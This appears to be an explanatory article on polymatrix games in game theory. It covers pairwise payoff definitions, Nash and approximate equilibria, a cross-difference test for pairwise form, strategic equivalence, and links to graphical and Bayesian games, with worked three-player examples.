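# Polymatrix games: many-player games built from pairwise payoffs

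## What is a polymatrix game?

In game theory, a game models several decision-makers, called players, whose results depend on one another's choices. A polymatrix game can have any number of players. Each player's payoff is a sum of smaller payoffs, one from every other player, and each of these depends only on what the two players in that pair do. Choosing a messaging app is roughly a polymatrix game if each contact on the same app is worth a fixed amount to the user. It is not one if the app becomes useful only once a whole circle of friends has joined, because then the value of one friend's joining depends on the others.

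Polymatrix games suit situations where a network of pairs fairly describes who affects whom. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, in *On a Network Generalization of the Minmax Theorem*, give the example of ideas and technologies spreading over social networks, where neighbours gain by agreeing. The pairs can also be rivals. Cai, Candogan and colleagues, in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, describe inspectors who each watch some exits and evaders who each choose one exit.

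### Actions, payoffs and equilibrium

Each player has a finite list of actions, which many papers call "pure strategies", and picks one without seeing what the others pick. A profile $s = (s_1, \ldots, s_n)$ lists one action for each of the $n$ players, and the payoff $p_i(s)$ is a number that measures how good that profile is for player $i$. Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over a player's actions. The players draw their actions independently, and each cares about their expected payoff, the average over all the draws.

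Now hold fixed what everyone except player $i$ does, and write $s_{-i}$ for those choices. A best response is an action that earns player $i$ at least as much as any other action would. Regret is the amount player $i$ could gain by switching to a best response while the others stay put. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's regret is zero. Simon and Apt (2012), in *Social Network Games*, write the condition as

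$$p_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \ge p_i(s_i', s_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every action } s_i' \text{ of that player.}$$

For mixed strategies, Cai and Daskalakis's *On Minmax Theorems for Multiplayer Games* equivalently requires every action that a player uses with positive probability to be a best response in expectation. The two conditions are equivalent because a mixed strategy's expected payoff is a weighted average of its actions' expected payoffs, so putting any probability on an inferior action lowers the average below the best available payoff.

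The inequality permits ties, so a player in equilibrium may have another action that does just as well. The inequality rules out only gains from one player switching alone, so two players might still both do better by switching together.

### Payoffs that add up over pairs

Simon and Apt define a polymatrix game by attaching to each ordered pair of players $i$ and $j$ a partial payoff $a^{ij}$, a function of the actions of those two players alone. Player $i$'s payoff is then

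$$p_i(s) = \sum_{j \ne i} a^{ij}(s_i, s_j).$$

The number $a^{ij}(s_i, s_j)$ does not change when a third player changes action, so $j$'s influence on $i$ never depends on third parties. This property also gives a test for whether a game is polymatrix.

The payoffs $a^{ij}$ and $a^{ji}$ need not be related, so player $i$ may gain from an interaction in which $j$ loses or is unaffected. The formula can also include a fixed bonus or penalty for a player's own action, whatever the others do, without a separate term. In Simon and Apt's games, for example, adopting a product reduces a consumer's payoff by a fixed "threshold". Simon and Apt include it by subtracting $1/(n-1)$ of the threshold from each of the consumer's partial payoffs.

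The same game can also be described by its interaction graph. The players are the nodes, and an edge joins two players if at least one of them gets a non-zero partial payoff from the other. Each edge has a bimatrix game, which is a two-player game given by two payoff tables, one for each player. A player picks a single action, uses it in every game on their edges, and receives the sum of the payoffs. In the formula, a missing edge corresponds to payoff tables of zeros.

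Each player in a polymatrix game must choose a single action and use it on every edge. If players could choose separately on each edge, the game would split into unrelated two-player games. As *Some coordination problems are harder than others* (2023) notes, this requirement also means that players have the same list of actions in each of their two-player games.

### The name

The term "polymatrix game" goes back at least to Janovskaja's *Equilibrium points in polymatrix games* (1968), published in the Lithuanian Mathematical Journal. Howson's *Equilibria of Polymatrix Games* (1972) gave a constructive proof that these games have equilibria. According to Alishah and Duarte's *Hamiltonian Evolutionary Games* (2015), Howson credited the concept to Janovskaja, whose name also appears in English as Yanovskaya.

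Later papers used other names. Judging by the titles in the reference list of *Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games*, Bregman and Fokin wrote about "zero-sum polymatrix games" in 1987 and "separable" zero-sum games in 1998. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou wrote about "graphical polymatrix games" in 2009, and found Bregman and Fokin's work only after proving their own results. Cai and colleagues define "a polymatrix game, or separable network game", and *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)* (2025) still uses both names.

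"Separable" alone is a risky search term because it also has a broader meaning. In Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Degenerate game*, a separable game is one whose payoffs are sums of products of functions, with one function for each player in every product. Every game with finitely many actions meets that condition, polymatrix or not. "Polymatrix" is also used more broadly. Alishah and Duarte apply it to populations of several groups, where members of the same group may also play against one another. Their equations describe polymatrix games in the usual sense only when the payoffs within each group are zero.

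### An example with three players

Suppose players A, B and C each choose 0 or 1. A and B get 2 each if they match, B and C get 1 each if they match, and A and C get 1 each if they differ. The interaction graph is a triangle, and the three conditions cannot all hold, because if A matches B and B matches C, then A also matches C.

The game has eight profiles, but swapping all 0s and 1s in a profile changes no payoff, so four rows cover them all. Each sum lists the partial payoffs in alphabetical order of the other player, so B's sum lists the part from A before the part from C.

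| Profile (A, B, C) | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Payoff of C | Regret of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) or (1,1,1) | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0,0,1) or (1,1,0) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0,1,1) or (1,0,0) | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| (0,1,0) or (1,0,1) | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 3, 3, 2 |

The profile (0,0,1) is an equilibrium because no player can gain by switching alone. If A switches to 1, it no longer matches B or differs from C, so its payoff falls from 3 to 0. If B switches to 1, it loses 2 from A and gains 1 from C, so its payoff falls from 2 to 1. If C switches to 0, it loses 1 for differing from A and gains 1 for matching B, so its payoff stays at 1.

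At (0,0,0), switching alone would lower A's payoff from 2 to 1 or B's from 3 to 0, and would again leave C's at 1, so this is also an equilibrium. C is indifferent between the two equilibria, but A prefers (0,0,1) and B prefers (0,0,0). C could also choose at random and the result would still be an equilibrium, since A and B do best to stay at 0 whatever the odds.

The players' payoffs add up to 6 in both equilibria. They would add up to 8 in three separate two-player games, because every pair could then get its preferred outcome. The total is lower in the polymatrix game because each player must play the same action on all edges.

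In another equilibrium, all three players choose 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each player then has the same expected payoff from either action, so nobody gains by switching. A and B expect 1.5 each, less than in any of the equilibria above, and C expects 1.

Suppose more generally that B plays 1 with probability $b$ and C plays 1 with probability $c$. A's expected payoff is $2(1-b) + c$ from action 0 and $2b + (1-c)$ from action 1. Neither expression contains the product $bc$, the probability that B and C both play 1, which would normally appear in a general three-player game. Here the payoff of each action is linear in the other players' probabilities, and much of what makes polymatrix games easier to handle depends on this linearity.

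*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) puts the linearity into a single matrix. Its formula concerns losses, which players want to keep small, but it works in the same way for payoffs. Stack all players' probabilities into one long vector, arrange all the partial payoff tables as blocks of one large matrix, and put zeros in the diagonal blocks, since nobody plays against themselves. The product of the matrix and the vector then lists what every action of every player would earn. For A, B and C the matrix is this one, where "A0" stands for A's action 0:

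| | A0 | A1 | B0 | B1 | C0 | C1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A0** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **A1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **B0** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **B1** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **C0** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **C1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A's payoff from action 0 at (0,0,1) is the sum of the first-row entries under B0 and C1, which is 3. The matrix is symmetric because the two players joined by an edge in this game always earn the same payoff from it, though the definition of a polymatrix game does not require them to.

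### Almost an equilibrium

Algorithms often stop at a profile that is only close to equilibrium. There are two common ways to measure how close, and both need a fixed scale, so we divide all payoffs in the example by 3, the largest total, to put them between 0 and 1. One measure is the ε-Nash equilibrium, in which every player's regret is at most ε. In the profile (0,1,1), A and B could each gain 1 before scaling, so it is a 1/3-Nash equilibrium.

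An ε-well-supported equilibrium is stricter because it requires every action that a player uses with positive probability to earn within ε of that player's best action. Suppose A and C play 0, and B plays 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. B's action 0 earns 3 and action 1 earns nothing, so B expects 2.7 and has a regret of 0.3, or 0.1 after scaling. A has no regret and C has less than B, so the profile is a 0.1-Nash equilibrium. But B sometimes plays action 1, which earns 1 less than action 0 after scaling, so the profile is not ε-well-supported for any ε below 1.

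The labels vary from paper to paper. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou use "ε-Nash equilibrium" for the stricter notion and "ε-approximate Nash equilibrium" for the weaker one.

### How much the pairwise form saves

In a game with $n$ players, $m$ actions each and no special structure, each player's payoff table has $m^n$ entries, one for each action profile. In pairwise form, each player has a table of $m^2$ entries for each of the $n-1$ other players, which makes $(n-1)m^2$ entries. With two actions each and ten players, the full table has 1,024 entries per player and the pairwise form has 36. With a hundred players, the full table has about $10^{30}$ entries, which no computer could store, and the pairwise form has 396. A sparse interaction graph reduces the count further, because a player with $d$ neighbours needs only $dm^2$ entries. If the ten players are arranged in a ring, each needs 8.

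Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. This is a weak requirement for a full payoff table, because the table's length is already exponential in the number of players. A polymatrix game has a much shorter input, so an efficient algorithm can't check every profile. Some tasks are still easy. For example, an algorithm can compute a player's expected payoff under mixed strategies by going through that player's $(n-1)m^2$ payoff entries once.

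In the example with A, B and C, the pairwise form is no smaller than the full table. Each player needs $2^3 = 8$ entries in the full table and $2 \times 4 = 8$ in the pairwise form. Even so, the pairwise form cannot express every table of eight numbers, because some of its entries are redundant. For example, if we add 5 to everything A earns from B when A plays 0, and subtract 5 from everything A earns from C when A plays 0, A's total stays the same in every profile. The documentation of QuantEcon's *polymatrix_game*, a software module for such games, shows a conversion from an ordinary payoff table only for two players, because the pairwise representation is not unique with more. The interaction graph can also vary, since such a shift can turn a table of zeros into a non-zero one and so add an edge without changing any player's total payoff.

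Each of A's two actions allows one such shift, so only six of the eight numbers are independent. Most three-player payoff tables therefore cannot be written in pairwise form.

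## What does it mean that one player's influence is independent of the others' choices?

In Simon and Apt's wording, the influence of one player's action on another player's payoff in a polymatrix game is "always the same, regardless what strategies other players select". Nearly the same sentence appears in *Coordination Games on Directed Graphs* (2016). It leaves open how to measure influence, and whether the "other players" include the one whose payoff is in question. The payoff formula settles both points. Suppose player $j$ switches from $s_j$ to $s_j'$ and everyone else stays put. Only one term of player $i$'s sum contains $j$'s action, so $i$'s payoff changes by

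$$a^{ij}(s_i, s_j') - a^{ij}(s_i, s_j).$$

This change is $j$'s influence on $i$. It depends on $j$'s two actions and on $i$'s own action, but not on what any third player does.

In the game with A, B and C above, A earns 2 for matching B and 1 for differing from C. When A and B both play 0, C's switch from 0 to 1 raises A's payoff from 2 to 3. If A plays 0 and B plays 1, the same switch raises it from 0 to 1, so C's influence is +1 either way. If A plays 1, C's switch lowers A's payoff by 1, whatever B does.

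The game is strategic because the effect of C's switch on A's payoff depends on A's own action. If the switch added 1 to A's payoff whichever action A chose, A would benefit but would have no reason to respond. If every influence were like that, each player would have an action that is best whatever the others do.

### A test for pairwise form

Someone who has only a table of payoffs, and no partial payoffs, can still find out whether a game is polymatrix. Hold player $i$'s action fixed, pick two other players $j$ and $k$, and hold everyone else fixed as well. Then compare $j$'s influence on $i$ before and after $k$ switches. The gap between the two is the cross-difference

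$$p_i(s_j', s_k') - p_i(s_j, s_k') - p_i(s_j', s_k) + p_i(s_j, s_k),$$

where the formula leaves out the actions that do not change. A game is polymatrix exactly when all such cross-differences are zero, for every player $i$, every action of $i$, every pair of other players and every choice by the rest.

One direction holds because no partial payoff of player $i$ in a polymatrix game contains both $s_j$ and $s_k$. The two plus terms and two minus terms that each partial payoff contributes to the cross-difference therefore cancel.

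For the other direction, choose a reference action $r_j$ for every player $j$. Start with all of $i$'s opponents at their reference actions and move them to their actual actions one at a time. Each move changes $i$'s payoff by some amount. Because the cross-differences are zero, that amount would be the same if any one of the opponents who have already moved went back to the reference action. Sending them all back, one after another, shows that each opponent's move has the same effect as it would have alone. Hence

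$$p_i(s_i, s_{-i}) = p_i(s_i, r_{-i}) + \sum_{j \ne i} \big[\, p_i(s_i, s_j, r_{-ij}) - p_i(s_i, r_{-i}) \,\big],$$

where $r_{-i}$ means that all opponents play their reference actions and $r_{-ij}$ means that all of them except $j$ do. Each bracket depends only on $s_i$ and $s_j$. The first term depends only on $s_i$, so it can go into the partial payoffs in equal shares of $1/(n-1)$, as Simon and Apt do with their thresholds. This gives a partial payoff for every opponent, and the game is polymatrix.

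In the example, A's payoff is 2 when all three players play the reference action, 0. B's switch to 1 changes that payoff by $-2$, and C's switch to 1 changes it by $+1$. The formula gives $2 - 2 + 1 = 1$ when both switch, which is A's actual payoff at (0,1,1).

With two players there is no pair of opponents to compare, so every two-player game passes and is trivially polymatrix. From three players on, the test is demanding. The right-hand side of the formula uses only payoffs from profiles in which at most one opponent leaves the reference action. If each of $n$ players has $m$ actions, that means one starting payoff and $(n-1)(m-1)$ changes for each action of player $i$, or

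$$m\,\big(1 + (n-1)(m-1)\big)$$

numbers in all. With ten players and two actions each, this comes to 20. Those 20 entries of a player's payoff table fix the remaining 1,004, and the game is polymatrix only if every one of the 1,004 agrees with the formula, for all ten players.

When actions lie on a continuous scale, as prices and quantities do, and $p_i$ is smooth, the mixed second derivative of $p_i$ with respect to the actions of $j$ and $k$ can replace the cross-difference. It is zero everywhere exactly when $p_i$ is a sum of two parts, one that leaves out $j$'s action and one that leaves out $k$'s. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016) use this fact from calculus for a related purpose in *Simple Characterizations of Potential Games and Zero-sum Games*.

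A standard model of competing firms passes it. In Hwang and Rey-Bellet's *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016), each firm $i$ chooses an output $s_i$, and the price falls in a straight line as total output grows. Firm $i$'s profit is

$$\Big(\alpha - \beta \sum_{j} s_j\Big) s_i - c_i(s_i),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants and $c_i$ is the firm's cost. Multiplying out gives a part that contains only $s_i$ and a term $-\beta s_i s_j$ for each rival. No term contains the outputs of two rivals, so the model is polymatrix if firms choose from finitely many output levels.

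### Games that fail the test

Independence in that model relies on the price falling in a straight line, even below zero. Suppose the price is 3 minus total output, firm A makes 1 unit, and B and C each make 0 or 2. A's revenue is 2 if neither rival produces, 0 if one does, and $-2$ if both do, so the cross-difference is $-2 - 0 - 0 + 2 = 0$. If the price cannot fall below zero, the last revenue becomes 0 and the cross-difference is 2. Once one rival has driven the price to zero, the other cannot reduce A's revenue further, so each rival's influence depends on what the other does.

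Four small games show other ways to fail. In each, A, B and C choose 0 or 1, and A earns either 0 or 1:

- Joint help: A earns 1 if B and C both play 1, whatever A does.
- Parity: A earns 1 if an even number of players choose 1.
- Majority: A earns 1 if at least two players vote for 1.
- Veto: A earns 1 if all three agree by playing 1, so any player can block the plan.

The table lists A's payoffs when B and C play (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), in that order.

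| Game | A's payoffs from 0 | Cross-difference | A's payoffs from 1 | Cross-difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint help | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Parity | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | −2 |
| Majority | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | −1 |
| Veto | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |

One non-zero entry is enough to rule a game out, so none of these games is polymatrix. The veto game passes when A plays 0, because A's refusal blocks the plan and nobody else has any influence. It fails when A agrees, because B's agreement is then worth something only if C agrees too. The messaging app that becomes useful only when a whole circle of friends has joined works the same way.

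Parity is the most extreme of the four. If C tosses a fair coin, B's switch doesn't change A's expected payoff, and vice versa, so B and C influence that payoff only in combination. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* includes a game of this type, where each player picks $+1$ or $-1$ and player 1 loses the product of the three numbers. The mixed derivative of player 1's expected loss from playing $+1$, with respect to the other two players' probabilities, is 4, but it would be zero in a polymatrix game.

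Competition for a single prize also violates this independence. If A holds one raffle ticket and B and C can each buy one or none, A's chance of winning is 1 if neither buys, 1/2 if one does and 1/3 if both do. The cross-difference is $1/3 - 1/2 - 1/2 + 1 = 1/3$ rather than zero, because the first rival ticket lowers A's chance by 1/2 and the second lowers it by only 1/6.

A game in which each player's money is a sum over pairs is not necessarily a polymatrix game either, because payoffs measure value to the player, and people often value an extra dollar less when they already have more. If A's payoffs in the running example were dollar amounts, and A valued an amount $t$ at $\sqrt{t}$, the cross-difference for action 0 would be $1 - 0 - \sqrt{3} + \sqrt{2}$, or about 0.68. The dollars would still come from separate pairs, but C's dollar would be worth more to A when B had paid nothing. A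 modeller who uses the pairwise form therefore has to assume that both the money and the players' valuations of it add up across pairs.

A game with tiny cross-differences fails the test just as parity does, so failing doesn't show how large the differences are. A later section measures how far such games are from pairwise form.

### Why the partial payoffs are not unique

The definition in *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)* requires only that suitable pairwise functions exist. There are always many of them once a game has three or more players. The earlier example, which moved 5 from A's edge with C to A's edge with B whenever A plays 0, is typical, because no other kind of change is possible. Two sets of partial payoffs describe the same polymatrix game exactly when

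$$\hat a^{ij}(s_i, s_j) = a^{ij}(s_i, s_j) + c^{ij}(s_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_{j \ne i} c^{ij}(s_i) = 0.$$

Such shifts leave every total payoff unchanged. To see that no other changes do, hold $s_i$ fixed and let only $j$ change action. Both sets of pairwise payoffs must give the same change in $i$'s total payoff, and only the terms for $j$ change, so the difference between $\hat a^{ij}$ and $a^{ij}$ cannot depend on $s_j$.

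This freedom explains why pairwise form uses 36 entries for each of ten players with two actions when 20 would be enough. For each of a player's two actions, eight of the nine shifts can be chosen freely and the ninth has to balance them, so 16 of the 36 entries are redundant.

The level of a partial payoff therefore has no meaning on its own, because "A earns 2 from B" can be true in one description of the game and false in another that fits the same payoffs. If A's action is fixed, B's switch changes A's payoff by the same amount in every description, but the amount A gains on one edge by changing its own action depends on the description. When B plays 0, A's advantage from playing 0 over 1 on the edge with B is 2 in the original description and 7 after the shift, while the advantage on the edge with C falls by 5, so we cannot tell from the payoffs alone which neighbour makes an action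 attractive.

The ambiguity disappears if we keep a separate term for each player's own action and set every partial payoff to zero when the neighbour plays the reference action. The formula from the proof does this, and it leaves exactly $m(1+(n-1)(m-1))$ numbers per player. This also makes the interaction graph unambiguous, because an edge appears only where one player's switch changes the other's payoff. Other authors make use of the ambiguity. Cai and colleagues, for example, shift payoff amounts between edges to rewrite zero-sum games, as the section on those games explains.

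### Games with the same incentives

A game can fail the test and still give its players the same incentives as a polymatrix game. In any game, we can add to player $i$'s payoff an amount $h_i(s_{-i})$ that depends only on what the others do. This amount cancels when $i$ compares two actions, so every player's best responses and regret stay the same, and therefore so do the equilibria.

Hwang and Rey-Bellet call a game "nonstrategic" if each player's payoff is unaffected by that player's own action. They call two games strategically equivalent if the difference between them is a nonstrategic game. *Decomposition of games* (2019) also uses the word "nonstrategic", for one of three components into which any finite game splits. "Passive" is another word for "nonstrategic".

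A modified version of the test detects games that are strategically equivalent to a polymatrix game. It requires player $i$'s cross-differences to be the same for all of $i$'s own actions, rather than zero. If they are, subtracting $p_i(r_i, s_{-i})$, for any fixed action $r_i$, from all of $i$'s payoffs leaves payoffs with zero cross-differences. The amount subtracted depends only on the others' actions. Conversely, adding $h_i(s_{-i})$ to a polymatrix payoff adds the same cross-difference for every action of $i$.

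In the table, only joint help passes the modified test, with a cross-difference of 1 in both columns. A earns 1 when B and C both help, but A's own action doesn't affect this reward, so we can drop it without changing anyone's incentives. If B and C also earn 1 each when they both help, their rewards are already pairwise, since each depends only on those two players' actions. The three-player game then has the same equilibria as a two-player game between B and C, with A free to choose any action. Parity, majority and veto fail because A's own action changes how B's and C's choices combine to affect A's payoff.

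Strategically equivalent games give players the same incentives but can give them different payoffs. Suppose each of two players can help the other, which lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. In equilibrium neither helps and both earn 0, though each would earn 2 if both helped. The gain of 3 depends only on the other player's action, so removing it gives a strategically equivalent game. In the new game, helping only lowers the helper's payoff, so the equilibrium in which nobody helps is the best outcome for both. Results about total payoffs, or about whether payoffs sum to zero, therefore may not hold in a strategically equivalent game.

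With two actions per player, strategic equivalence leads to a very compact description. *On Influence, Stable Behavior, and the Most Influential Individuals in Networks* (2013) labels the actions $+1$ and $-1$ and defines a "linear influence game", in which player $i$ earns

$$x_i \Big( \sum_{j \ne i} w_{ji} x_j - b_i \Big).$$

Here $x_i$ is $i$'s action, the weight $w_{ji}$ measures how strongly $j$ pulls $i$ towards the same action, or away from it if the weight is negative, and $b_i$ is a threshold. The paper contains a proof that every two-action polymatrix game has the same equilibria without randomisation as some linear influence game, and the reverse. A footnote extends the result to mixed strategies, since the conversion only drops terms that the player cannot affect. Each weight is a quarter of a cross-difference on one edge, this time between $i$'s own action and $j$'s:

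$$w_{ji} = \tfrac14 \big[ a^{ij}(1,1) - a^{ij}(1,-1) - a^{ij}(-1,1) + a^{ij}(-1,-1) \big].$$

No shift between edges can change this number. For ten players, nine weights and a threshold replace the 20 numbers per player.

If action 0 is relabelled $-1$ in the running example, A's weights are 1 for B and $-1/2$ for C, and the threshold is 0. A's payoff is $x_A(x_B - \tfrac12 x_C)$ plus a constant of 1.5. B's influence on A is twice as strong as C's, so A always does best to match B. C's payoff is $\tfrac12 x_C(x_B - x_A)$ plus a constant of 1. In both of the equilibria without randomisation in the previous section's table, A and B play the same action, so their influences on C cancel and C is indifferent.

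Some games outside this class still have the same best responses as a polymatrix game, as long as nobody randomises. Suppose we subtract 0.1 from A's payoff in the veto game whenever A agrees. A should then agree only if both B and C do. The same is true in a pairwise game where agreeing gives A −3, plus 2 for each other player who agrees. But A's best responses in the two games differ when B and C each agree with probability 1/2. By agreeing, A expects to gain $1/4 - 0.1 = 0.15$ in the veto game and to lose 1 in the pairwise game.

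No polymatrix game can reproduce even A's preferences under parity, where A prefers action 1 when B and C differ and action 0 when they match. In a polymatrix game, A's advantage from playing 1 instead of 0 is the sum of one part that depends on B's action and another that depends on C's. Its values when B and C play (0,0) and (1,1) must therefore have the same total as its values when they play (0,1) and (1,0). For parity, the first total would have to be negative and the second positive.

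### Why correlation among the others does not matter

So far the players have randomised independently. Now suppose that the others' actions may be correlated, for instance because they watch the same signal. Let player $i$ play $s_i$, and let $x_j(s_j)$ be the overall probability that player $j$ plays $s_j$, known as $j$'s marginal probability. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, whether or not the terms are independent, so

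$$\mathbb{E}\big[p_i(s_i, s_{-i})\big] = \sum_{j \ne i} \sum_{s_j} x_j(s_j)\, a^{ij}(s_i, s_j).$$

The right-hand side contains only the opponents' individual probabilities, not their joint probabilities. Cai and colleagues use this fact in a proof about zero-sum polymatrix games, but it holds in any polymatrix game because it requires only pairwise payoffs.

Suppose A plays 0 in the running example, and B and C each play 0 half of the time. If B and C always match, A gets 2 or 1 with equal probability. If they always differ, A gets 3 or 0 with equal probability. If they toss separate coins, all four payoffs are equally likely. A's average payoff is 1.5 in all three cases. In the joint-help game, the same three cases give A averages of 1/2, 0 and 1/4 respectively, so A would need to know how B and C coordinate to calculate its average payoff.

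Only polymatrix games have this property. Suppose that, for each action of player $i$, the expected payoff depends only on the others' marginal probabilities. A fair coin that picks between $(s_j, s_k)$ and $(s_j', s_k')$ gives $j$ and $k$ the same marginal probabilities as one that picks between $(s_j, s_k')$ and $(s_j', s_k)$, so $i$'s expected payoff is the same under both. Setting the two averages equal makes the cross-difference zero, so the game is polymatrix by the cross-difference test.

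The saving is large when there are many players. In general, it takes 511 probabilities to describe how nine opponents with two actions each behave together, but a player in a polymatrix game needs only nine, one for each opponent.

Correlation between a player's own action and the others' actions can change that player's expected payoff. If A and B follow the same coin and C tosses another, A always matches B and expects 2.5 instead of 1.5. The equation above does not cover this case, because it takes $s_i$ as given and assumes that the others' probabilities do not change with it. In a polymatrix game, A's expected payoff depends only on the joint distribution of A's and B's actions and the joint distribution of A's and C's, not on any further correlation among all three.

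The equation does cover a player who considers dropping a correlated plan and committing to a single action. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues prove a version of it for polymatrix games with two actions per player in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026). Under any joint distribution, player $i$'s average advantage from action 1 over action 0 equals the advantage $i$ would have if the others randomised independently with the same marginal probabilities. This average is over the whole distribution. If players first learn which action the plan assigns to them, that may tell them something about the others' actions, so they must use the others' probabilities conditional on that assignment.

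When players adjust to one another over repeated rounds, their past actions can form a correlated distribution even if no one planned it. To work out what a fixed action would have earned on average over those rounds, a player in a polymatrix game needs only to count how often each neighbour chose each action.

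## Which other games can be written or approximated as polymatrix games?

Every two-player game is polymatrix, and a polymatrix game with many players can also be reduced to a two-player game. *A Direct Reduction from k-Player to 2-Player Approximate Nash Equilibrium* (2010) shows how to replace all the players of a polymatrix game with two "super-players". In an approximate equilibrium of the two-player game, one super-player's mixed strategy contains a block of probabilities for each original player, and rescaling each block to add up to 1 gives that player's mixed strategy. These strategies form an ε-well-supported equilibrium of the polymatrix game if the two-player equilibrium is accurate enough. Larger polymatrix games require greater accuracy.

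### Graphical games

Kearns, Littman and Singh introduced graphical games in 2001. Each player is a node in a graph and has a payoff table that covers only their own actions and those of their neighbours. The neighbours' actions can combine in any way to determine the payoff, whereas in a polymatrix game a player's payoff must be a sum of pairwise payoffs.

*A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (Blum, Shelton and Koller, 2011) gives the example of landowners on both sides of a road who each build a factory, houses or a shopping mall. A landowner's payoff depends on what they build and what their neighbours to the north, south and across the road build. Each landowner's payoff table therefore has at most $3^4 = 81$ entries, however long the road is. With 20 landowners, a payoff table covering everyone's choices would have about 3.5 billion entries.

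Whether the road game is also polymatrix depends on the payoffs. If each factory next door lowers the value of houses by the same amount, the effects add up, and three tables of nine entries are enough for each landowner. But if houses are worth 1 with no factory next door and 0 otherwise, a second factory does no further harm. The cross-difference for two neighbours is then $0 - 0 - 0 + 1 = 1$, so the game is graphical but not polymatrix.

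For the opposite case, let 20 players choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 for every other player who makes the same choice. The pairwise form uses 19 tables of four entries for each player, or 76 numbers. Each player's payoff depends on every other player's choice, so a graphical game would need an edge between every two players and a table of $2^{20}$ entries, just over a million, for each player.

The comparison assumes a limit on how many neighbours each player has in a graphical game. Without a limit, every game is graphical, because the graph can connect every pair of players. Cai (2010), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Multiplayer Zero-Sum Games and Coordination Games*, uses "graphical game" in this wider sense and describes polymatrix games as graphical games in which every edge is a two-player game.

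### Social network games

Simon and Apt study a kind of polymatrix game in which consumers influence one another's choice of product. Each consumer $i$ has a list of available products and can also choose none, which earns 0. A weight $w_{ji}$ between 0 and 1 measures how strongly consumer $j$ influences $i$, and the weights on $i$ add up to at most 1. Influence can run one way only, as from a celebrity to a fan. Each product $t$ also has a threshold $\theta(i,t)$, greater than 0 and at most 1, which measures $i$'s resistance to adopting it. A consumer who adopts $t$ earns

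$$p_i(s) = \sum_{j:\, s_j = t} w_{ji} - \theta(i,t),$$

where the sum runs over the consumers who influence $i$ and have adopted the same product. Consumers whom nobody influences earn a fixed positive amount from any product on their list.

These games are polymatrix because each neighbour who adopts $t$ adds the same weight whatever the other neighbours do, and a fixed threshold can also be written in pairwise form. The games also have a property that Simon and Apt call "join the crowd", meaning that a consumer's payoff never falls when more people choose the same product.

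A consumer's decision can still depend on several neighbours at once. Suppose three friends each have weight 1/3 and the threshold is 0.9. Adopting earns 0.1 if all three friends have adopted and a negative amount otherwise, so the consumer waits for all three. Only the decision is all-or-nothing, since each friend adds 1/3 to the value of adopting, whereas the messaging app is useless until everyone has joined. Some social network games have no equilibrium without randomisation, as a later section explains.

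### Two-player games with private information

In a Bayesian game, each player has private information, called a type, such as whether their costs are high or low. The types come from a probability distribution that all players know. Each player learns only their own type, then chooses an action. Payoffs can depend on everyone's types and actions. A strategy specifies what the player would do as each type. In a Bayesian equilibrium, the player's choice as each type is a best response given what they can infer about the other players from that type.

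Howson and Rosenthal (1974), in *Bayesian Equilibria of Finite Two-Person Games with Incomplete Information*, proved that the equilibria of a two-player Bayesian game are the Nash equilibria of a certain polymatrix game. They used what they called a "Selten model", which treats each type as a separate player. Methods for solving polymatrix games, which were new at the time, therefore applied to Bayesian games too. Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2014), in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Polymatrix Games*, set out the conversion in detail:

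1. Make each type of each original player a player in the new game.
2. Join every type of the first player to every type of the second. Two types of the same player never meet, so they get no edge.
3. On the edge between types $t$ and $u$, put the two-player game that the original players would face if they had those types.
4. Multiply $t$'s payoffs on that edge by $\pi(u \mid t)$, the probability that the opponent has type $u$ when one's own type is $t$. Multiply $u$'s payoffs by $\pi(t \mid u)$.

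If $r^{tu}$ is the first player's original payoff table for types $t$ and $u$, type $t$ earns

$$\sum_u \pi(u \mid t)\, r^{tu}(s_t, s_u)$$

in the new game. This is exactly what type $t$ expects to earn in the Bayesian game, so each type has the same regret in both games, and both have the same exact and approximate equilibria.

For example, suppose Ann and Bob each choose between café 0 and café 1. Each is in a sociable or a solitary mood, and earns 1 if they meet when sociable, or if they don't meet when solitary. The probability is 0.4 that both are sociable, 0.3 that both are solitary, 0.1 that only Ann is sociable, and 0.2 that only Bob is. Ann is sociable half of the time, and when she is, Bob is too with probability $0.4/0.5 = 4/5$. The other weights are calculated the same way.

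| Edge | Ann's type earns | Bob's type earns |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable Ann, sociable Bob | 4/5 if they match | 2/3 if they match |
| Sociable Ann, solitary Bob | 1/5 if they match | 1/4 if they differ |
| Solitary Ann, sociable Bob | 2/5 if they differ | 1/3 if they match |
| Solitary Ann, solitary Bob | 3/5 if they differ | 3/4 if they differ |

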